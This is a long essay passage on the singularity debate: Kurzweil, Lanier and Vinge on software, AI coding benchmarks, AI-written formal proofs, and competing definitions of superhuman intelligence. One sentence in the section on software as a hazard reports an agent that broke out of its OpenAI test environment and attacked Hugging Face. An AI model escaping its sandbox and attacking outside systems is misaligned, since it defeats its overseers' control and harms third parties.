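The economics has held up better. Quiggin reposted the review at the end of November, and the introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applies it to the current boom. The cost of using AI is collapsing and demand is growing fast, but perhaps not fast enough to repay what companies have spent on data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could take over the economy. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged, investors will lose most of their money, though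 society will still gain a great deal. Quiggin finds the second outcome slightly more plausible but says no one can be sure.

### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Many experts thought Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 was absurd when he first made it, but with three years left, it is no longer absurd. AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics and do much of the programming at the companies that build them. In January 2026, FAI reported that some of its scholars thought AGI had already arrived. It also cited the AI Futures Model, which forecast fully automated programmers by 2031, and the forecasting site Metaculus, which put "strong AGI" at 2033. Both forecasts are close to Kurzweil's, and both were made before the year's most striking results.

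Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, as *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes it, is a machine that can "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, that includes nursing, plumbing and raising a child, and 2029 is probably too early. For intellectual work at a computer alone, 2029 now looks like a reasonable guess. Someone other than Kurzweil should judge whether he was right, since he scored his own past forecasts at 86% accurate and outside assessors scored them much lower.

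A correct date would only partly vindicate his reasoning. He expected the main breakthrough to come from copying the brain region by region, but it came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of text. He had mentioned that possibility too, writing in 2001 that computers would learn to read by the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature. That is roughly what happened, though some years later than he predicted. He was also right that cheaper computing and rising spending on it would make seemingly hopeless methods practical.

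Much less evidence supports the date of 2045, which depends on a merger between brains and machines. The progress of AI in data centres does little to show that such a merger will be possible, or that people will want it.

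## Was software expected to hold the singularity back?

The early argument over the singularity was largely about software. Few people doubted that chips would keep getting faster for a while, but nobody knew how to write a program that could think. Kurzweil allowed about ten extra years to develop the software. Jaron Lanier thought software might prevent the singularity altogether, and Vinge later described what the world would look like if it did.

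### Lanier's brittle software

A runaway needs a first program good enough to design its own successor. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote that humans had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He thought people who expected a runaway were really hoping that computers would somehow become clever as they became faster, and then write the program themselves.

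Ordinary software gave him little reason to share that hope. Computers doubled in speed for a given price about every year and a half, while programs grew slower and more bloated until they had used up the gain. He called this "a reverse Moore's Law". Around 1990, for example, his laptop took an hour to index his files for searching, and by 2000 the indexing ran overnight on a far faster laptop. He admitted that the description was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

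Part of his explanation is mathematical. The work a program does often grows faster than its data. If a program compares every file with every other, a thousand times as many files means about a million times as many comparisons, so a computer a thousand times faster still takes a thousand times as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections to them, which delayed data transfers.

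Lanier's main complaint was that software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". He explained this more fully in *The Gory Antigora*, a 2006 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. Evolution can work by small steps because a small change in DNA usually makes little or no difference to an animal, whereas changing a program slightly often crashes it, and nobody learns anything from the crash.

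Brittleness leads to *lock-in*. Once programmers have built new software on top of old software, any change to the old part may break everything above it, so they leave it alone. Lanier's example is the computer file. Until the mid-1980s some influential computer scientists, including Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, opposed files because different formats would be incompatible. UNIX, Windows and even the Macintosh used files anyway, and Lanier thought physicists would give up the photon sooner than computer scientists would give up the file. He had hated UNIX in the 1970s, and in 2000 he was dismayed that the industry was placing its hopes in Linux, a free operating system built on the same design.

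Lanier wanted to know whether software is unwieldy because people are careless or because of something intrinsic to software. A cleverer machine could fix problems caused by carelessness, but it would run into any intrinsic difficulty too. He called this question the most important one about the future of mankind, if the forecasts of Kurzweil and others had any credibility.

He suspected that the difficulty was intrinsic, though he claimed only "metaphorical support" for this. In every system he knew of, the layers that could change quickly could not change much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. For the same reason, he doubted that a neural network running on Linux could grow until it had an insight and rewrote the operating system it ran on.

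If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, Lanier expected maintenance to occupy almost every living person, on "a planet of helpdesks". But he also thought the faults that drove users crazy were the species' best insurance, because bad software would make dangerous technologies slow and expensive to develop. In 2006 he added that finding a way to get rid of software's brittleness would remove this protection and make a very fast takeoff possible.

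### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in 2001 that complex software can be very reliable, citing the programs that land airliners and monitor patients in critical care. He said he knew of no crash that automatic landing software had caused. This is a good answer to the claim that complex software always breaks, but Lanier wanted software that was both reliable and easy to modify. He accepted that people could get close to this at great expense. Landing software is reliable partly because its makers test it heavily and change it cautiously.

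Kurzweil responded to the charge of software bloat by inviting Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep asking for more, and that if they stopped, faster hardware would soon remove the delays. He also asked why lock-in had not prevented the internet from growing. This slightly misses Lanier's point, since lock-in stops people from changing old layers of software rather than from adding new ones, and each new layer makes the old ones harder to change.

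Kurzweil had been developing software for forty years, and he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. His evidence was that three or four of his people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year in the 1970s. If that means one person-year instead of twelve, productivity had doubled about every seven years, which is close to his estimate. It is still one man's recollection of his own companies. He put the doubling time for hardware at one year, and the two rates separate quickly:

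| Years after 2001 | Programmers' productivity | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 |
| 12 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 18 | 8 | 262,144 |
| 24 | 16 | 16,777,216 |

On these figures, by 2025 programmers would be 16 times as productive and computing about 17 million times as cheap. Hardware fell well short of that, judging by Nvidia's 2025 graphics card, with computing per dollar growing between about 12,000-fold and 400,000-fold, depending on the type of arithmetic. Even so, the gap that Lanier complained about was real, and Kurzweil, by his own numbers, expected it to become very large.

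Kurzweil could accept the gap because he didn't expect programmers to write intelligence line by line. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers used neural networks and other methods that organise themselves as they learn. Such systems could become more complex without becoming as brittle as programs made of explicit rules. He cited the brain as proof that this could work. He estimated that the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections. The genome specifies a process, which together with experience gives the brain most of its detail. By analogy, the program that starts a runaway could be quite short.

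This was the strongest part of his reply, but he mentioned its main drawback only in passing. The designer of a self-organising system often cannot predict what it will do, so engineers who avoid brittleness in this way understand the result less well.

### Vinge's four futures

In April 2005 Vinge spoke to USENIX, an association of people who build and run computer systems. Vinge (2005) advised them not to believe any single trend or grand projection, but to work out several credible futures. He described four, three of which followed from what might happen to Moore's law.

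In *The Machines Stop*, all the computers fail together. Vinge doubted that software would be the cause, as long as people used many different programs for the same job. That protection is weaker when many computers run the same program. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. Vinge was more worried about chips, because similar semiconductor parts were in almost everything and an electromagnetic pulse could destroy them all at once. Tiny embedded computers had made most goods "as cheap as dirt", but they had also put society "way out on a limb". He thought people ignored this danger because they couldn't quantify it while the rewards kept growing. One of his remedies was to encourage hobbyists who work without semiconductors, because they might save civilisation even if they didn't save many lives.

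In *Legacy Software Forever*, progress levels off, perhaps because programmers cannot manage complexity beyond a certain limit. They spend their time either digging through old code or reinventing it. Vinge offered a mock law for this future, in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power then adds a fixed amount, so exponential progress in chips produces only linear progress in software. In Kurzweil's less gloomy figures, programmers' productivity grows as the sixth root of computing power, which is slow but still exponential.

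The third future was the singularity, which Vinge still considered the most likely outcome apart from disasters. He expected programming to change as the singularity approached, and one of his suggestions was "programming as an exercise in training/teaching". The new software would waste enormous amounts of computing power, and the source of the waste would be hard to find. He asked whether people should trust such software with life-critical applications, but did not answer.

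The fourth, *Ubiquitous Law Enforcement*, was a future of total surveillance that Vinge did not find mysterious. It needed only a few more years of progress in hardware and what he called "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software.

Vinge thus treated dangerous dependence on computers as part of an alternative to the singularity. But only the collapse rules out a singularity, and the same cheap chips drive both the dependence and the singularity. He had said that his scenarios marked out extremes, and the world of 2026 combines features of several. It depends on chips as heavily as in the first scenario, still runs a lot of old software as in the second, and has AI that improves as fast as the third would require.

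### The Age of Failed Dreams

In a talk two years later, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) suggested that one plausible reason the singularity might not happen is that people never work out how to "do the software". He called the result the Age of Failed Dreams.

The scenario starts with large projects that try to use the new hardware and fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. The Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk mentions billion-dollar failures at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the IRS. Full automation makes the failures worse. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but one programming error in an automated system might make twelve collide at once. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails, although no physical limit is in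 sight. Finally, research into new materials stagnates because it also needed better computers.

This is the reverse of Kurzweil's feedback loop, with bad software slowing progress in everything that depends on it. It also resembles Quiggin's case, in which demand for computing responds too weakly to falling prices. Vinge imagined excellent entertainment, huge databases that nobody could exploit, and ageing nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was, though he still thought the singularity was more likely.

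The weak point in his argument turned out to be its assumption about demand. Large software projects, such as government databases, can fail for years without reducing demand for hardware, provided that some other kind of software can use the extra computing power. Large neural networks can use almost any amount, and companies have spent heavily on data centres to train and run them.

### Programs that nobody wrote

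Lanier was right that people could not write a program that thinks, but they did not need to. Engineers write a comparatively short program that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the network predicts text well, and then train it further on particular tasks. Kurzweil was right to bet on learning systems, and Vinge's remark about programming as teaching came even closer to what happened.

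Lanier's argument about layers has held up worst. He gave a neural network running on Linux as an example of a layer that could change quickly but never enough to rewrite the layers below it. Such networks now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They are also used well beyond those companies. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

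Kurzweil's six-year doubling described people with gradually better tools, so faster chips could help only so much. When AI writes the code, a company can get more programming done by adding computing power. The gap between hardware and software may close much faster than his figures implied.

But the software AI writes is mostly ordinary code, which is as brittle as it was in 2000. A model will usually understand a request with a misspelled word, but the program it writes will still fail if one name is misspelled. AI has therefore greatly increased the amount of brittle software, even though it is not brittle in this way itself.

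### Code that works and code worth keeping

Lanier had allowed that some of software's faults "might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code". His example was the failure to plan ahead. Making the next programmer's work easier takes time and money, so each programmer takes a shortcut that leaves the code a little harder to change.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has found similar habits in AI. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that models struggle to infer what the user wants, to respect unstated constraints, and to anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. Cognition's benchmark measures this with tasks from real open-source projects. More than 20 developers who maintain such projects spent over 40 hours on each task and decided what a change must do before they would accept it into the project. In one kind of task, the request describes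 a bug in one part of a program, and a thorough programmer would also fix the same bug in a neighbouring part.

In October 2026 the best model in Cognition's results, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that a change scores zero if it breaks any rule that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it, and otherwise earns a weighted score for quality. The overall score can therefore be lower than the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. If 60% of the changes broke no such rule and earned 82% of the available points on average, the overall score would be about 49%. So at most about half of Fable 5.2's changes were unfit to merge, and the true share is probably lower.

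The result shows that writing a program that works and writing one that is easy to maintain are different skills. It does not show that AI writes worse code than people do, because maintainers reject plenty of human work too. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reported a similar gap on another benchmark. GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of the tasks, more than any rival, but only 15.9% once design quality also counted. Claude Fable 5 solved fewer tasks, 46.5%, but still solved 29.1% under the stricter standard. Both models are now out of date, and such scores rise quickly. Lanier's complaint about short-sighted programming still holds for now, but it is no longer safe to call the problem intrinsic to software.

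### From insurance to hazard

Lanier's idea that bad software protects humanity has become much less convincing. It relied on the assumption that faults would obstruct everyone who tried to do something dangerous with a computer. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now easily find and exploit the many bugs in most software. Each old fault becomes more useful to an attacker as AI becomes more capable. The agent that broke out of its OpenAI test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face gave some idea of the possible consequences.

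One defence is *formal verification*, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property and a computer checks every step. The proof covers all the inputs it describes, including those nobody thought to test. Until recently, this took too much work to be practical. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel of 8,700 lines. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

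Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that writing proofs suits AI well because, although language models sometimes produce nonsense, the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, observed that verified code was still rare in production in May 2026 because it was so expensive. In October, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

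Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for the project, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than five and a half years to read them all. The checker does this instead, so people rely on one piece of software to check another, but the checker is small enough for them to inspect.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee only that programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to 239 particular test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip, a simpler design than the x86 chips in most PCs. A library could meet all these conditions and still give wrong answers.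 The seL4 proof established a much stronger property, that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable.

Some of the limits are already changing. A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on an x86 chip. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof covers the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine code.

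A harder limit is that somebody must decide what to prove. The blog kirancodes.me gives an example from a verified compression library. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it.

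Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties that a proof covers instead of talking about "formally verified software". He points out that a checked proof needs no human review, but the definitions and the model of the machine do, and that even celebrated verified systems such as seL4 have had bugs. Engineers can often state precisely what correct behaviour is for a database engine, but there is no formula for a user interface. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying what they should prove. Their company sells help with writing specifications, but Keles reaches much the same conclusion.

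In 2005 Vinge guessed that proofs would remain confined to "extremely-constrained applications". He underestimated how many programs people would be able to verify, though the properties they prove are still narrow. Demand for proofs also comes from the use of AI agents to write programs. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, writes that people don't fully understand the programs these agents write, so they need some other reason to trust them. A proof can provide that reason even if people still don't understand the program.

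### The old layers

Lanier's complaint about lock-in has held up better than his others. In 2000 he was appalled that the industry's great hope was Linux, a copy of UNIX, and 25 years later the most advanced proofs about software are about Linux programs. In 2006 he also complained that UNIX makes people use computers through a command line. AI companies now test their agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which the agents work through a command line.

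AI should make it much cheaper to replace an old program. It helps less with lock-in, which arises because so much else relies on the old program's behaviour. A Terminal-Bench task quoted by Cognition illustrates both points. The agent must write a replacement for part of NetworkX, a widely used library for analysing networks, that runs at least 5,000 times faster. A speedup that large would be a strong answer to Lanier's complaint about bloat. But existing programs must be able to use the new version without modification, so it has to preserve the conventions of the programming language Python, such as treating the number 1 as equal to "True".

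## What would count as surpassing human intelligence?

Vinge says the singularity begins when someone creates an intelligence greater than human. AI systems already do some intellectual work better than any person, but they fail at other work that competent people manage, such as writing code that is easy to maintain. Whether they have surpassed human intelligence depends on which people they are compared with and on which tasks.

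The lowest standard is outperforming a typical person. The comparison must cover a wide range of tasks, since a pocket calculator beats most people at arithmetic. A harder standard is outperforming the best expert in each field. No human meets it, because someone who excels at chemistry, for example, is usually unexceptional at law. I. J. Good set a still higher standard when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.

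A machine could outperform any individual person and still do worse than an organised group of people with good tools. For example, a machine that outdid each engineer at a chip company might still design worse chips than the company does. The comparison with groups matters most for the singularity because groups produce most new technology.

The standard also rises as machines improve, because the human group can use them. Vinge's example in 1993 was a person with a doctorate and a workstation. In 2026 the workstation runs AI, so a machine working alone has to beat people who have the same machine to help them. It can do that only when the people no longer add anything, which an experimenter could test by removing them and checking whether the results get worse.

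### Faster minds and different minds

Vinge distinguished two ways of being more than human. One, *weak superhumanity*, is a mind like a person's that runs faster, such as a prisoner he imagined who thinks a million times faster than the captors. He guessed that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would feel to the prisoner like about 57,000 years.

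*Strong superhumanity* is a different kind of mind. Vinge could not say precisely what it would be like, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running far faster than normal. He wondered whether a thousand years of living like this would give the dog a single human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably still be unable to do algebra. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to life after the singularity.

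The dog example shows that speed can't make up for an ability a mind lacks altogether, but it doesn't show that people lack any such ability. Dogs can't write down what they learn for other dogs to build on, whereas people got from Euclid's geometry to general relativity with much the same brains. There may be ideas that no person could grasp in any amount of time, but nobody has shown this. For people living alongside a superhuman mind, the distinction between ideas they could never grasp and ideas that would take them a thousand years might not matter much, because both would be out of reach.

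The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), renamed Vinge's two kinds and added a third. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing system across many general fields. It does best on problems it can split into parts and work on in parallel. Bostrom thought each kind could eventually build the others.

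OpenAI's use of up to 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem looks like an early, narrow case of the collective kind. But adding agents does not always help. *rTaste* (2026) gave AI models a new scientific paper and asked for five cheap follow-up experiments. On average, a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent running on the same model. The finding is tentative because language models audited the results, but it fits Vinge's point about the dog, in that more thinking of the same kind may not produce a better idea.

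### Legg and Hutter's formula

All these standards use people as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without one. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

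The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. It can be any rule that takes everything the agent has observed, received and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including its probabilities, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
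- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

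The weights are needed partly because giving infinitely many environments equal weight would not produce a usable total. They also mean that agents score higher if they prefer simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

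Suppose one game takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. The simple game has a weight of 1/1,024 and the complex one about 1/1,000,000, so earning 1% of the reward in the simple game adds more to an agent's score than playing the complex game perfectly. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue, which could play only chess, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

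Planning also counts toward intelligence. In one of their environments, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. Climbing and sliding takes two turns and earns more than five times as much as resting for two turns, but an agent that looks only one step ahead will climb only by accident.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to find the first environment whose K exceeds a billion bits and print its description. That short program would itself describe the environment in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Researchers can only approximate the score, for example by testing an agent in environments made from randomly generated programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*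 (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical test of this kind.

The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Legg and Hutter knew that it could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be large. They considered AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by definition. They chose a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment where one arbitrary way of behaving earns normal rewards and any departure from it earns no further reward. An AIXI designed for that machine follows the arbitrary rule to avoid losing all future reward. By changing the reference machine in this way, they could bring the original AIXI's score as close as they liked to the minimum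 and push almost any other agent's score towards the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Their machines are contrived, and a sensible person would not pick one, but nobody has found a rule that singles out the natural choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights, although it supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many settings.

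Legg and Hutter deliberately leave computing power out of their formula because they care about what a system can do. An impossibly large table of ready-made answers could therefore score as highly as a clever program, which they accept. They count consciousness only if it affects performance. They also don't require the agent to choose a goal, since the environment supplies the rewards.

Humans have no score on this measure, which is its biggest gap for anyone asking about the singularity. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments, but noted that much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. They wondered whether some learning programs that existed in 2007 might already match or surpass people on the measure.

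### Learning instead of skill

The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees with measures like this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a known task shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much it practiced and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes the same point with the example of children, where people use the word "gifted" for fast learners rather than for "walking encyclopedias".

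Chollet measures the gap between training and test by the length of programs. He takes the shortest program that does perfectly in training and asks how many bits it takes to turn it into one that does well enough in the test. The difficulty is that number divided by the length of the finished program, so if the change takes 300 bits and the finished program is 1,000 bits long, the difficulty is 0.3. If the training solution already works, the difficulty is zero and the task needs no intelligence in his sense. Nobody can compute these lengths either, so in practice he relies on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that assume only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

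Chollet also rejects a single absolute scale for all possible minds. People seem generally intelligent to one another because they test one another on human tasks. They can find a nearly shortest route through a few dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. They pack two-dimensional shapes well, three-dimensional ones badly and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet compares this to physical fitness, since an athlete who can run, swim and climb still could not survive long on Venus. He therefore wants to measure AI against people on human tasks, and he accepts that a machine could surpass people by learning more efficiently or over a wider range of tasks.

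By this standard, the largest language models do not look superhuman. They train on trillions of words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 20,000 years to read one trillion. The comparison is a little unfair, because evolution gave people a head start that a new network lacks, and a trained model can pick up some tasks from a few examples, but people still seem to learn far more from much less text.

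Legg and Hutter argued against definitions of intelligence that reward efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. This argument works against counting brain size or computing power, but less well against counting practice. Their own formula gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly, since slow learners miss out on rewards, but it doesn't account for what an agent studied before the test began.

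Which view is more useful depends on the concern. A machine that can do the work of a laboratory will speed up science however much training data it needed. But if the concern is how a machine will cope with something new, how efficiently it learns matters a great deal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while Chollet's can become so tight that it measures little except aptitude for one type of puzzle.

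### Better without a single scale

Kevin Kelly, who had criticised Kurzweil's milestone charts, thinks the question is confused. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he writes that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that does not make it cleverer. Kelly expects AI to produce many strange kinds of mind, each better than people at some things. He adds that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no one machine will do everything better, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, even though machines as a class outrun and outlift people.

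The computer scientist Ed Felten replied with a baseball example in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but Felten writes that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than he is because they beat him at each skill.

A player who scores 9 for running and 8 for throwing is better than one who scores 4 and 3, no matter how much weight we give each skill. But if one player scores 9 and 3 and the other scores 4 and 8, which one is better depends on the weights. So Kelly is right that many comparisons between minds have no definite answer, but it doesn't follow that none do.

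A reader of Felten's post pointed out that people know what skills a centre fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. Without one, nobody can check that a machine is better than humans on every dimension. For the singularity, though, a machine only has to be better at whatever drives technology forward, which includes solving problems, designing things and deciding what is worth trying.

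Kelly's comparison with physical machines also weakens his argument. The industrial revolution transformed society without any machine that could do everything. Specialised machines such as cranes and locomotives together replaced a great deal of human muscle, and a collection of specialised AI systems could do the same for intellectual work. The trade-off he described has also limited AI less than he expected, since a single general model now writes programs, solves mathematical problems and answers exam questions in dozens of subjects.

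As *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes, such systems combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman performance in others, and even within one field they can mix real insight with errors that few people would make. Like Legg and Hutter, the paper defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but it argues that any way of reducing this to one number is arbitrary. If that is right, then machines will overtake people gradually, as Felten forecasts, in one dimension after another rather than on a single date.

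### AI against people in 2026

Answering exam questions was one of the first areas in which AI surpassed individual people. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on it using tools. No individual could get near that score, because doing so would take specialist knowledge in fields from classics to chemistry. But specialists wrote the questions and knew the answers, so a committee of them should still do better. The exam also includes only questions that somebody has already answered.

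*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system with physicians on hard simulated cases. The system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. It clearly outperformed the physicians who took part, but this doesn't show that it would beat a hospital team of specialists or do as well with a frightened patient who leaves things out.

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can surpass organised groups of people. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been unproved since 1859 when it was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. Generations of experts had worked on it with every tool they had, so no committee or textbook could have supplied the answer.

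In October, Klainerman wrote that he did not think such proofs make AI superior to mathematicians. He contrasts Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas changed all of algebra. Klainerman thinks AI's work so far is more like Abel's. He also argues that standard tests of intelligence miss some of the most important human abilities, such as choosing a worthwhile goal and knowing when to give up on it.

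Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, disagrees. He predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics as a whole, including at proposing conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible, but his reasons are mostly about how present systems learn, and those systems have surprised mathematicians all year. He is still right to distinguish finding a proof from finding an idea that reorganises a subject, because evidence that AI can do the first is only weak evidence that it can do the second.

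Researchers have begun to measure how well AI models choose between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. Those researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test used only judgments they felt strongly about. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Experienced researchers were estimated to agree 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

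With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is not far from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models and found them near chance, with GPT-6.2 Astra below it. So there is no sign yet that this ability improves along with the others. One reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that the researchers and the model both had too little basis for their judgments. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the model did little thinking and could not search the web.

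A test like this could never show that AI had surpassed people, because it counts every disagreement with the experts as a mistake, even when the AI's judgment is better. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether AI can anticipate the research that people go on to publish, acknowledges the same limit. It therefore also had experts compare AI proposals with human papers without knowing which was which, leaving out work where the AI and human choices matched. The experts judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. This weakens the argument that the models' taste is different but equally good, though only carrying out the proposals would settle the question.

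### Minimal AGI and the Einstein Test

Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and the definitions he uses there again compare machines with people. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his three-level scale. *Minimal AGI* is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. *Full AGI* covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence lies beyond both. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%.

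Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, proposes a stricter test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AGI in two to three years and defines it as a system that thinks at a human level across a broad range of abilities. In his "Einstein Test", researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

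The early cut-off limits what the system can learn in advance, as Chollet asks. It also answers Klainerman, who asks what training process could lead from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. But it is an odd test of human-level intelligence, because almost every human would fail it. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a system might fail for lack of training data. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. A pass would be much more informative, but the system would still start with an important clue. Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

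Legg and Hassabis both expect AGI soon, but their forecasts may differ by several years. Legg's earlier timetable puts full AGI between about 2030 and 2034. Hassabis expects AGI by late 2029, and if his AGI has to pass the Einstein Test, it is much like Legg's full AGI.

| Standard | Evidence in late 2026 | Has AI surpassed people? |
|---|---|---|
| One typical person | 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam | At exams, yes; Legg still treats minimal AGI as a forecast |
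| Best expert in each field | 83% to 36% against physicians on hard simulated cases; 60% to 77% on TASTE | In some fields |
| Organised groups with tools | Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs | On some mathematical problems |
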